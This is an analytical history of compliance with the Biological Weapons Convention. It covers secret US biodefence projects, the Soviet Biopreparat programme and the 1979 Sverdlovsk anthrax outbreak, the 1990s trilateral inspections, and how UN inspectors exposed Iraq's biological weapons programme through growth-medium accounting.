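In Clear Vision, which ran from 1997 to 2000, the Central Intelligence Agency had a contractor build and test a small bomb based on a Soviet design, filled with harmless stand-ins for germs. In Bacchus, in 1999 and 2000, a Pentagon agency set up a small production plant in Nevada to find out whether terrorists could build one with ordinary commercial equipment without being noticed. The plant made about a kilogram of harmless bacteria. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax,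 described by Russian scientists in a 1997 journal article, that could overcome Russia's standard vaccine.

The argument for all three was that nobody can defend against a weapon without understanding it. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke made this case in the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001). She said the United States had a vaccine that worked against known strains and wanted to test it against this one. It had been asking Russia for a sample since 1997 without receiving one. Clarke added that no work on the strain had begun, and that lawyers had so far concluded that such work would comply with the treaty.

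Clarke told reporters that the convention allows "small quantities of a known agent" for defensive study, though neither "small" nor "known" appears in Article I. Clarke had no figure when asked how much of the anthrax would be acceptable, and promised to look for one. Officials reportedly planned to make a gram or less, an amount readily consistent with testing a vaccine.

Critics therefore concentrated on the type of agent. According to the Acronym Institute, Alexander Gorbovsky, a senior official in Russia's Munitions Agency, said that developing vaccines was allowed but "developing a new strain of anthrax would be a violation of the ban". This argument was awkward for a Russian official because Russian scientists had made the strain first. Clarke's position was equally awkward. When a reporter asked whether the United States thought the Russian work had complied with the treaty, Clarke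 said only that Washington was concerned about the spread of such technology.

Enemark thinks the fairer reading favours Jefferson, because the project responded to a known threat. That seems right, but the justification is narrow because it depends on the strain already existing elsewhere and on Russia's failure to share it. A Russian institute had applied in August 2001 for a licence to send the strain to the United States, which would have had much less reason to make its own once a sample arrived. If a laboratory instead invents a new pathogen because an enemy might one day do so, it creates the threat it says it is studying, and any state could use the same reasoning to justify almost any agent.

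Bacchus raises a different problem because its bacteria were harmless, so the first paragraph of Article I was hardly an obstacle. Enemark nevertheless calls its legality "at best questionable", because the United States had assembled everything needed to make a biological weapon except the germ. This objection goes further than the text, since the second paragraph bans equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes, which doesn't cover commercial equipment for growing bacteria. But Enemark does identify a real gap, because the treaty does not limit how quickly a state could start making weapons if it changed its mind.

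Clear Vision is the hardest of the three to defend. Before the tests, some government lawyers had argued that they were lawful as long as the United States had no offensive aim. Others thought that a bomb was prohibited whatever its purpose. After the disclosure, officials said that the device lacked a fuse and other parts of a working weapon, which helps their case somewhat. But a device complete enough to show how the real bomb spreads germs is probably complete enough to count as equipment designed for that use. Enemark suggests that American law may have misled the lawyers, because the domestic statute exempts delivery systems held for protective purposes and the treaty does not.

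Seth Brugger (2001) found in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that other governments said little about the research. No state took a complaint to the Security Council, where the United States could have vetoed an investigation.

The secrecy may have done more damage than the research. The Harvard Sussex Program's editorial *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001) argued that other states would generally be reassured if a government routinely declared the location and content of its defence work. The same information, leaked to a newspaper, could help officials elsewhere who wanted to start forbidden work. Clarke said that publishing the details would help the countries the United States was trying to defend itself against. This is a fair reason to keep test results secret, but a weaker one for concealing a project's existence. Several former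 officials said that even the Clinton White House had not known the full extent of the work.

### Telling defence from offence

After anthrax letters killed five Americans in the weeks following the September 11 attacks, the small US biodefence programmes of the 1990s gave way to a large one. Jonathan Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment* put federal spending on civilian biodefence at $414 million in 2001 and the request for 2005 at about $7.6 billion.

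Official views of what counts as defence had also changed. In 1989 David Huxsoll, the commander of the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, told the Senate that the convention prohibited research to make germs more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. In 2004 the deputy director of a new federal biodefence centre presented a plan that included genetic engineering and new ways of delivering an agent. Enemark observes that the deputy director's summary of the tasks, from acquiring and growing agents to packaging and dispersing them, would describe a weapons programme equally well. In a 2005 report, the State Department cited published Chinese studies of airborne bacteria and viruses and accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme.

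Leitenberg had tried to find a line between offensive and defensive research as early as 1970, in a study for a Stockholm peace research institute. He concluded that one could perhaps tell them apart, but mostly by knowing or suspecting the purpose of the country's whole programme. He admits that this is circular, because the research is supposed to be evidence of that purpose.

Outsiders can badly misjudge a single experiment. The Sunshine Project accused a German military laboratory of moving into offensive work because it had bacteria with added resistance to antibiotics. According to Leitenberg, the laboratory had received the bacteria from Sweden with the resistance genes already in them. Biologists routinely use such genes as markers to track their experiments, and these genes did not make the bacteria resistant to the drugs doctors prefer for treating the disease.

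A whole site gives better evidence. In 1993 an American military intelligence centre listed 40 features that tend to distinguish a weapons plant from a legitimate one, including military funding, the absence of any commercial product and special buildings for filling munitions. Many of these features also fit an ordinary high-security laboratory, so they are useful only in combination. The most telling ones appear late, when a state begins to produce in bulk and fill weapons. The quantity clause is most useful at that stage, because testing a vaccine does not require anthrax in bulk.

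### Would numbers help?

In the 1990s states negotiated a protocol to add declarations and inspections to the treaty, but they never adopted it. Their 1994 mandate allowed them to consider lists of agents and threshold quantities, and Russia pressed hard for both. Russia also wanted the protocol to define terms that the treaty leaves undefined, including "biological weapon".

Russia argued that inspectors need an objective standard. Suppose a team finds 200 grams of a dangerous bacterium in a military laboratory. Article I sets no threshold quantity, so the team's verdict may depend on how far it trusts the host country. A threshold would make it harder for a government to explain away a large stock and would protect an innocent laboratory from a politically motivated accusation.

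Britain, the United States and other Western countries replied that a threshold would in effect license everything below it. If the limit were ten grams, a state planning an attack could lawfully hold nine, train its staff, and grow the rest after deciding to attack. It could also spread permitted amounts over many laboratories. A vaccine company might exceed the limit for a peaceful reason. Opponents also feared that a list of agents with quantity limits would gradually replace the general-purpose criterion and leave new agents outside the ban. Some suspected that Russia wanted thresholds to shield its own military laboratories.

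Agreeing on the numbers would have been difficult too. In 1993, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service published a list of warning signs, reproduced by Leitenberg, that included any vessel for growing microbes holding more than 50 litres. The American list from the same year put the figure at 500 litres, with the caveat that legitimate plants also work on a large scale. A tenfold difference would matter far more in a legal limit than it does to an analyst weighing dozens of clues together.

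For living agents the Western reply is stronger, because a limit on quantity offers little protection when the agent can be regrown. Russia was still right that the clause is vague, which became clear when a reporter asked the Pentagon for a figure. Numerical thresholds need not make smaller amounts lawful. In the Chemical Weapons Convention they mostly determine what a state must declare, and the purpose test still applies to any amount. A biological treaty could likewise require states to report every laboratory that works with certain agents, or every plant above a certain capacity, without exempting smaller ones from the purpose test. Without a protocol, states have relied on review conferences, held every five years, to clarify Article I. Nicholas Sims, a specialist on the treaty at the London School of Economics, wrote in 2001 that one of the conferences' informal functions was to record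 agreed readings of the treaty's terms. The conferences work by consensus, so a single government can block a reading that would count against its own research.

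## The Soviet biological programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in April 1972 and became one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official texts and receive ratifications. It then built the largest biological weapons programme on record. The other two depositaries, the United States and Britain, suspected a violation by 1980, but the treaty gave them no right to enter a Soviet laboratory. They understood the scale of the programme only after one of its research directors defected in 1989.

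### Biopreparat

Many of the new laboratories belonged to Biopreparat, which the Soviet government presented as a civilian developer of medicines and vaccines. David Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, dates its founding to 1973, while other accounts give April 1974. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty before either date, and the treaty entered into force in March 1975. Kelly, a British microbiologist and government adviser, later took part in all the visits that the three depositaries made to one another's sites.

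The cover was hard to disprove because Biopreparat's factories did make drugs, vaccines and pesticides. A real vaccine maker would also need the large fermenters and high-security laboratories that a visitor saw.

By most estimates, Biopreparat employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people in five main weapons research institutes, several pilot plants and design offices, and five factories with both civilian and military uses. Its first deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He counted about 30,000 people in Biopreparat and more than 60,000 in the whole programme, including the armed forces and other ministries. The totals depend partly on who is counted, since many of the factory workers probably made only civilian products and knew little of any wartime plans.

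The Ministry of Defence controlled the programme, not Biopreparat, and had its own closed institutes at Sverdlovsk, Kirov and Zagorsk. Kelly places Biopreparat, the part of the programme that foreigners eventually visited, at the periphery, where it gave the programme a respectable exterior and passed expertise and technology to the military.

The Soviet government kept factories that could switch to making weapons in wartime. It began hiding such capacity inside new civilian plants in the 1950s, and the first large one was at Berdsk, near Novosibirsk. Another opened at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan in 1982. Alibek, who once ran it, said it could make hundreds of tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to start.

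Article I barely covers an idle plant of this kind. As with the American Bacchus project, there may be no dangerous germs on site, and the fermenters are ordinary commercial equipment. The Soviet government could explain the spare capacity as a reserve for making vaccine in an epidemic, which many countries would like to have. Yet the plant gave the Soviet Union a short breakout time, which is how long a party would need to reach a forbidden result with what it already has, once it decides to break the rule.

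### An outbreak with two explanations

In April 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, began to fall ill with fever, coughs and difficulty breathing. Many died within days. Doctors confirmed on 11 April that the disease was anthrax, and new cases appeared until the middle of May. The affected area extended south from Compound 19, a microbiology facility that belonged to the Ministry of Defence, not Biopreparat.

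Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on meat from infected animals. People can catch anthrax by eating such meat, by touching it or by breathing in spores, the dormant form of the bacterium. The three routes produce different illnesses, but foreigners without access to patients or bodies could not tell which had occurred.

The reports reached the Western press early in 1980. In March, while the treaty's members were holding their first review conference in Geneva, the United States asked Moscow to explain the outbreak, citing the members' promise in Article V to consult one another. Moscow answered within days that the cause was bad meat and that the matter had nothing to do with the treaty. Washington could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto.

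Some serious people thought the meat explanation might be true. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government on the case, doubted the theory of a military accident. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, the intelligence came mostly from Soviet doctors at second hand. It contained no sign of intestinal anthrax, which Meselson thought made the sources less credible. A Russian-speaking American professor who had been living in the city also reported seeing nothing extraordinary that April.

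In 1988 two Soviet physicians brought a detailed account of the outbreak to the United States. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that they described 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. The physicians traced the cases to an outbreak that began among livestock south of the city in late March. The members of Meselson's group who heard them thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

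Contaminated meat was a reasonable explanation at the time. Anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle had died of it that spring. The explanation was also consistent with the public health campaign, in which posters warned people against uninspected meat and officials at highway checkpoints confiscated and burned meat entering the city from the south. But fire brigades also washed the outsides of buildings and trees in the worst-affected district, which would do little about contaminated meat.

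The US government had meanwhile hardened its position. In a 1984 report to Congress, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, it correctly found that the Soviet Union maintained "an offensive biological warfare program and capabilities". In the same passage, it accused Moscow of involvement in the use of toxin weapons, a reference to the "yellow rain" that refugees from South-East Asia had described. Meselson and others argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings, and Washington never produced evidence that settled the question. Readers outside the government had no good way to tell which of the two charges to believe.

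### Mapping the victims

Meselson had been asking since 1986 for permission to take independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. He and his team went in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and went back in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources.

The most useful document listed 68 people who had died, with their birth years and home addresses. Officials had compiled it from KGB records so that the Russian government could compensate the families. The team compared the list with gravestones in the part of the cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, notes on 42 autopsies and lists from hospitals. The team also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, along with nine survivors or their families, mainly to learn where each patient had been during the day in early April.

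The team counted 66 deaths, after excluding three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and adding one unidentified man. It also found 11 survivors. It knew where 66 of these 77 patients both lived and worked.

It then mapped where each of them had probably been in the daytime. For 57 of the 66 patients, that place was in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 south to the city limit. Three more worked elsewhere but lived inside the strip. To cause this pattern, contaminated meat would have had to reach people in the strip but almost no one on either side.

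Five patients who lived and worked in other parts of the city made it possible to narrow down the date of exposure. They were army reservists who had attended classes that week at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. The classes began at 8:30 on Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home each evening. They had therefore breathed in the spores during the day, no earlier than that Monday. The first recorded illness in the city began on 4 April.

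The wind records then pointed to a single day, 2 April. The airport, ten kilometres east of a ceramics factory inside the strip, had logged wind direction every three hours. Between the reservists' arrival and the first illnesses, that was the only day the wind blew along the line of the strip, and it did so from early morning until evening. During the rest of April, fewer than two per cent of the readings showed a wind from that direction.

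Meselson and colleagues found records or published reports of livestock anthrax in six villages, all along an extension of the same strip and up to 50 kilometres from Compound 19. In Abramovo, the farthest, seven sheep and a cow died or had to be slaughtered, the first of them on 5 April. The villagers whose sheep had died said that nobody there had caught the disease, which counts against the theory that such animals had killed dozens of people in the city. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered earlier, on 28 March, in another village, but the team found no record of a diagnosis.

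The head of the committee that President Boris Yeltsin had set up to oversee biological and chemical disarmament was among the Russians who doubted the outbreak's military origin. Sceptics objected that a leak should have caused most cases right beside the source. The team answered with a standard plume model. In the model, the dose along the centre of the cloud fell 40-fold between 300 metres and three kilometres from Compound 19, but the cloud widened and reached more people. Added up across the cloud's width, the dose fell only fourfold. The team also did not know exactly where people inside the two military compounds had been.

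No victim in the study was younger than 24, though children lived in the district. The team could suggest only that older people may have been more susceptible or that few children were in the path of the cloud. Some people fell ill up to six weeks after the release, much later than doctors would then have expected. A single leak could still explain these late cases, because experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks.

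### Tissue and genes

Two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and tissue from the autopsies. They published their findings in 1993 and concluded that the victims had inhaled the spores. The bodies showed bleeding and tissue death in the chest lymph nodes, which receive spores from the lungs. The bacteria had also spread through the blood and damaged many victims' intestines. This damage may have made the official diagnosis more convincing to doctors who saw only part of the evidence.

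Geneticists later studied the preserved tissue. In *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008) placed one patient's bacteria in one of 12 known subgroups of the species and found a genetic marker they had seen in no other strain. In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) assembled draft genomes from two victims. The strain was closely related to two live vaccine strains, one of them Russian. Sahl and colleagues looked for signs of genetic engineering, including added drug resistance, and found none.

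Meselson called the 1994 study "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *anthrax probe points to military lab*. The study proved the source of the outbreak, but not a breach of the treaty. The team estimated that the released spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, a wide range because experts disagreed about how many spores it takes to infect a person. Officials at Compound 19 said that in 1979 they had been developing a better vaccine. A laboratory that tests vaccines on animals might well hold a gram of spores, and the strain was ordinary, so neither the type nor the quantity of the escaped agent ruled out a permitted purpose. Meselson and colleagues wrote that what the compound had been doing "remains to be learned".

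Alibek later gave a different account, in which workers at a weapons production plant removed an exhaust filter and the next shift started the machinery without it. This fits the map and the wind, but Alibek had not been there and was repeating what colleagues told him. The case that Compound 19 was making weapons depends more on testimony of this kind, and on what else is known about the Soviet programme, than on the outbreak itself.

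### Two defectors

Kelly writes that by the mid-1980s the United States and Britain had an impressive catalogue of intelligence on the programme, but their leaders had not acted on it. Late in 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's main laboratories, and he described a programme about ten times as large as Western governments had suspected. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit some of the sites.

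Diplomats then spent months negotiating how many places the experts would see, for how long and on what terms. The Soviet side used the time to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories. A joint British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. According to Kelly, the only earlier international inspections of suspected biological weapons work were some visits to West German plants in the 1950s and 1960s.

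The hosts obstructed the team at almost every stop. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, they barred it from the plague laboratories and from chambers for testing airborne germs, citing quarantine rules. In Leningrad, they said the milling machines were for grinding salt and the test chambers, some built to withstand explosions, were for agricultural projects.

At Koltsovo in Siberia, home of the Vector institute, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox. Senior officials contradicted them but could not explain why the virus was there. In 1991 the official Soviet smallpox collection was still in Moscow, so any amount of the virus at Koltsovo needed explaining.

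In December 1991 a Soviet team made a return visit to four American sites. At a former arsenal in Arkansas it saw derelict filling lines and crumbling bunkers from the programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. The Soviet Union officially concluded that the United States had a mothballed capability. According to his memoirs, Alibek, a member of the team, privately concluded the opposite, and this contributed to his decision to leave. After defecting he confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived its visitors.

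Yeltsin, by then the leader of independent Russia, confirmed in April 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological programme. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying of the Sverdlovsk outbreak that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region when the outbreak occurred in 1979. He gave no details, and Russia had still not released the promised results of its official investigation when Meselson's team published its study.

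### The trilateral agreement

The president's admission did not give outsiders access to the laboratories. In September 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States issued a joint statement, usually called the trilateral agreement, on how they would check that the programme was over. Russia stated that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled production lines and closed test facilities. It agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. The three states left military sites for further talks.

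In an early test that November, a commission of Russian academics examined Pasechnik's old institute on Yeltsin's orders. The British and American observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing improper in the institute's current work, and the observers were frustrated because they considered the inquiry superficial.

British and American teams then visited four sites, two in October 1993 and two in January 1994. The visits required only 24 hours' notice, though bad transport sometimes stretched this to a weekend. The larger difficulty was deciding where a site ended. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations, and Russia insisted on a legal definition that counted each organisation as a separate site. The teams could therefore visit a neighbouring organisation only if they gave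 up one of their other visits.

At three of the four sites, the teams still saw evidence of weapons-related activity since 1975. They found large-scale production equipment in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines, and much stricter containment than the plants' declared work required. At Obolensk, the fourth site, the teams mainly looked for signs of dismantlement. Some equipment there was eventually destroyed.

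Russia insisted on equal treatment, so its experts visited two Pfizer sites and a government animal disease laboratory in the United States. They also visited Evans Medical, a medical company in Liverpool, which the Russians suspected of making anthrax. Evans had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, and with official help it answered the inspectors' questions comfortably.

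Pfizer, by contrast, feared so much for its trade secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. One of the two sites had been a weapons plant at the end of the Second World War, and the visitors found only 1940s remains there. Kelly thought neither visit was likely to compromise the company's secrets, but the episode alarmed the American drug industry, which later opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

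The talks broke down over the military sites. In 1994 the United States and Britain gave Russia a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. Russia's account, which followed in October, fell well short of what they had expected. Moscow also wanted access to American and British facilities in other countries, and the three governments argued over the timing, number and length of visits. Other business with Russia seemed more urgent and more likely to succeed. The process ended after the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state about it in April 1996 and received no reply.

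Kelly concluded that the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the places the teams saw and provided evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991. But they produced no "smoking gun" and never established whether Russia had stopped. He thought the demand for reciprocity was especially damaging because it turned an inquiry into one country's violations into an exchange of accusations. Reciprocity may, however, have been the only way to keep Russia taking part.

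### What the United States says now

The US State Department (2025) stated in an April report that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is violating Articles I and II of the treaty. Article II requires states to destroy prohibited items or divert them to peaceful uses. The department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and can now produce and deploy biological weapons for a range of military objectives.

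The evidence in the public version of the report falls well short of supporting its conclusion. The report points to costly renovations at the military institute in Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, which worked on weaponizing viruses in Soviet times. It also relies heavily on Russian secrecy as evidence. In the annual declarations that treaty members have made a political commitment to submit, Russia has repeatedly reported "nothing new to declare" about its defence research and has never listed its military sites. Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme.

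A government with a purely defensive programme might also renovate an old virus laboratory and keep the work secret. Russia's silence about the Soviet years is harder to excuse, since an honest account would do today's government little harm if the work had really ended. The department may have much better evidence that it cannot publish. But the public record more strongly supports the charge that Russia never accounted for what it inherited than the charge that it has a usable weapon today.

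Russia rejects the accusations. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed an earlier edition of the report as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The State Department recorded no discussions with Russia on the subject in 2024.

A recent death shows how little outsiders can still check. Around the start of October 2026, a 28-year-old researcher at the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of an infection. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026) relied on media reports and a statement by a regional leader. Within days, Russia told the World Health Organization that there were no plague cases in the city, according to The Irish Times' *What do we know about death of anti-plague researcher in Siberia*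 (2026). The State Department formally asked Moscow for more information, according to Knox's *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026). By mid-October, officials had ruled out pneumonic plague but had not named the infection, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026).

None of this is evidence of weapons work. Public health laboratories that study dangerous germs also have accidents, and the Soviet anti-plague network began as a real effort to track and prevent outbreaks. But foreign governments again had to ask Moscow for the facts.

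### Could routine inspections have caught it?

The 1990s visits are the best available evidence on what regular inspections might have achieved, and people can read them in two ways.

On the optimistic reading, the visits did remarkably well. The hosts had months to prepare for the first round, while the teams had only a few days, little chance to study documents and constant arguments over taking samples. They still found test chambers, hardened production halls and an unexplained stock of smallpox virus. Such things are hard to hide because they are built into the site or because junior staff have to know about them. Under a system of declarations, each institute would also have had to describe its work in writing each year, and inspectors could have compared the equipment with the description. The operators of a supposed pesticide plant would have had to explain why it had space for a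 weapons-filling line.

On a pessimistic reading, the teams succeeded because they knew where to look. They chose the first four sites using Pasechnik's detailed knowledge, and Kelly stresses that, without honest declarations, they had to judge what they saw against intelligence. An inspector without that intelligence, sent to Leningrad with a form describing a drug laboratory, might have accepted the explanation about salt. Even with this help, the visits did not produce conclusive proof. British and American experts with access to the same observations came to differ widely over whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

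Both readings have some merit, and the answer probably differs for each part of the programme. Routine inspections would have had their best chance of working at the Biopreparat institutes. Many of these were new in the 1970s and 1980s, so inspectors could have followed their construction if the system had begun in 1975. The Soviet government would have found it much riskier to put explosive test chambers in supposedly civilian laboratories if foreign inspectors had visited every few years. It might have moved the work to military sites, but it would have lost much of the benefit of its civilian cover, including easier contact with foreign scientists and suppliers.

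The reserve factories would have been harder to assess. Inspectors could have noticed the hardened buildings and unused capacity, but the Soviet government could have said they were for civil defence and epidemics. A finding would have raised suspicion without proving a violation. It could still have been useful, because other governments would have known roughly how fast the Soviet Union could start production.

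Routine inspections would probably have failed at the military institutes. The Soviet Union might not have declared the institutes, or might have declared them as defence laboratories and restricted access on grounds of national security. Russia refused to open them even in the 1990s, when it was weak, wanted Western help and had admitted to the programme. Kelly doubted that any procedure devised by then could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good. He thought this would require a full account from Russia itself.

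For Sverdlovsk, a right to investigate the outbreak would have been more useful than a right to inspect laboratories. A visitor to Compound 19 in early 1979 would have found a military laboratory whose staff said they were working on a vaccine. But a team allowed to interview patients, attend autopsies and collect weather records in May 1979 might have disproved the meat explanation within weeks. Meselson's group disproved it 13 years later using a compensation list, a cemetery and the airport's wind readings, without interviewing anyone inside Compound 19.

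## How inspectors exposed Iraq's biological programme

Inspectors in Iraq had far stronger rights than the British and American teams that visited Russia in the same years. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War, and in April 1991 the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Its Resolution 687 gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It also created the UN Special Commission to check the declaration and supervise the weapons' destruction. Trade sanctions and an oil embargo stayed in force in the meantime.

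Within four years the Commission had shown, largely from purchase records, that Iraq was hiding a biological weapons programme. Before the 2003 war, gaps in the same accounts led people to believe wrongly that Iraq still had such weapons.

### Powers beyond any treaty

The Commission described its methods in an April 1995 report, published in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Its inspectors could arrive without notice, search records, interview staff, take samples and tag equipment. They monitored some 80 biological sites, including hospitals, universities and breweries, and ran 24 cameras at the most important ones. They also had helicopters and a high-altitude U-2 surveillance plane. The Commission worked in Iraq for more than seven years, far longer than a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which ends within days.

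The Biological Weapons Convention gave the inspectors none of these powers. Iraq had signed it in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after resolution 687 invited it to, so it was not a state party when it built its programme. A signatory has a duty under international law not to defeat a treaty's purpose before ratifying, but that duty is much weaker than Article I. The resolution was also broader than Article I, which omits research, because it covered "all research, development, support and manufacturing facilities" connected with the weapons.

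The resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq. Iraq had to disclose everything, and the Commission had to verify what it disclosed. In April 1991 Iraq denied having any biological weapons programme. It later admitted only to a small military research project at Salman Pak, where it said ten people had written ten papers before the work stopped in 1990.

### A plant for animal feed

Iraq said that another site, Al Hakam, made single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from microbes in tanks. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare* (2004), written by the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, the coalition did not know about Al Hakam during the Gulf War. It bombed an infant-formula factory instead, mistaking it for a key weapons site.

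UN inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991. The fermenters could have belonged to a feed plant, but the air filters were harder to explain. The original design included fine filters for both the incoming and outgoing air in the animal house. Iraq said they were meant to stop animal diseases from spreading. The Commission replied that a building for experiments with infectious germs would need such filters, but one for feeding animals would not. A supplier also told the Commission that Iraq had ordered similar filters for the laboratory building. Iraq denied this, and when inspectors asked for the ventilation plan, it said that page had been lost.

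Al Hakam's history was also odd. Iraq claimed it would be one of the world's largest single-cell protein plants, yet could not produce any public announcement of the project. No foreign contractor or supplier had visited. Iraq had bought a fermenter for the plant with a certificate stating that it would go to a different site under a different organisation.

These were good reasons for suspicion, but a secretive government at war might build an ordinary factory in much the same way. As with the Soviet reserve factories, the building alone could not show what it was for. The cameras could not show this either, because Al Hakam really was doing civilian work by the time they were installed.

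Iraqi officials had noticed a weakness in their cover story that Al Hakam made single-cell protein. One told the Iraq Survey Group that an economic study had estimated the country's need at 70 tonnes a year, while the plant could make only kilograms. Iraq began to enlarge the plant in 1993, partly to make the story believable, and so increased its capacity to make weapons agents while under UN inspection.

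### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

The stronger evidence came from growth medium, the nutrient mixture on which microbes feed. It is much easier to account for than microbes, which multiply and so make the treaty's quantity clause ineffective. The amount of medium used should equal the amount bought minus the amount left.

In autumn 1994 the Commission reviewed everything it knew about Iraq's biological work and tried to draw up a material balance for equipment and growth medium, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Iraq would not or could not produce many of its records, so the Commission had to ask the governments of countries that had supplied Iraq. The Middle East Policy Council dates the breakthrough to late that year, when the Commission discovered what a purchasing division of the military industry ministry had imported on behalf of the health ministry.

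The division had bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988 alone. Iraq said the medium was for hospital laboratories, which use it to identify infections. But by Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the shipments would have lasted about two centuries, and the manufacturer guaranteed the material for only four or five years.

Iraq answered that someone had made a one-off mistake over quantity and packaging. The Commission could test this explanation in several ways:

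- Hospitals normally buy growth medium in packages of a kilogram or less, because it spoils soon after opening. These shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.
- The order covered only a few types, and not the ones that hospitals use most.
- The health ministry had gone on buying small packages through its own import office. It bought a few kilograms of two types only months after the military division had bought 2¼ tonnes of them.
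- The Commission had information that Iraq bought more in 1989 and 1990, so the supposed mistake had happened again.

Inspectors found about 22 tonnes in storage, leaving about 17 tonnes unaccounted for. Iraq said it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed them, along with all the paperwork, after the Gulf War. By this account, the drums had gone only to regions that later had riots, not to the area around Baghdad. Nobody had tried to resupply the hospitals afterwards, although tonnes of the same material were in storage. Iraq produced documents to show the deliveries, but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

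The missing 17 tonnes would have been much weaker evidence on their own, because a badly run health service can lose large amounts of material. The Commission's case was strong because the declared use was known to consume very little, and each of Iraq's explanations conflicted with some independent fact.

Other purchases also suggested a weapons programme. The military division had bought a dryer and machines for filling containers. Iraq said the dryer was for a pesticide project, but it was better suited to weapons work. The division had also tried to order virulent strains of anthrax. Iraq denied this, but the supplier confirmed it.

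In April 1995 the United Nations published the Commission's cautiously worded finding of "a high risk" that Iraq had bought the items for weapons and used some of them. The accounts could not show what Iraq had grown. In February, after a closed UN briefing, Wright (1995) reported in the Los Angeles Times that the programme was meant to develop cholera, tuberculosis and plague, none of which appeared in Iraq's later disclosures. The Commission's April report was more accurate, noting that the types of medium suited anthrax and botulinum toxin, but the Commission could draw on the research Iraq had already declared at Salman Pak.

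### What Iraq admitted, and when

At the end of May 1995, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told the Commission's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, that Iraq would deal with the biological question in late June if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. On 1 July, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and had made two agents in bulk at Al Hakam, but it denied putting them into weapons.

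Later that month, Commission experts read a draft of the written declaration and suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and growth medium to account for the missing tonnes. They advised Iraq not to submit the draft. Iraq submitted essentially the same account on 4 August as its "full, final and complete disclosure", and threatened to end all cooperation if the Security Council made no progress on sanctions by the end of the month.

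Three days later General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. Iraq dropped its deadline, and on 17 August it told Ekeus to disregard the declaration submitted less than two weeks earlier. It now admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the Gulf War. The United Nations' second *Note by the Secretary-General* that year (1995) sets out the new account, in which Iraq decided in 1974 to acquire biological weapons and made at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a poison from mould. It deployed the filled weapons at four places in January 1991.

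Iraq blamed General Hussein Kamel for the concealment and said he had not told the country's leaders about it, but the Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam Hussein had endorsed the decision to hide Al Hakam. On 20 August the Commission collected a large store of documents from a farm Hussein Kamel owned. Only about 200 of them concerned biology, and many of those were reprints from foreign journals.

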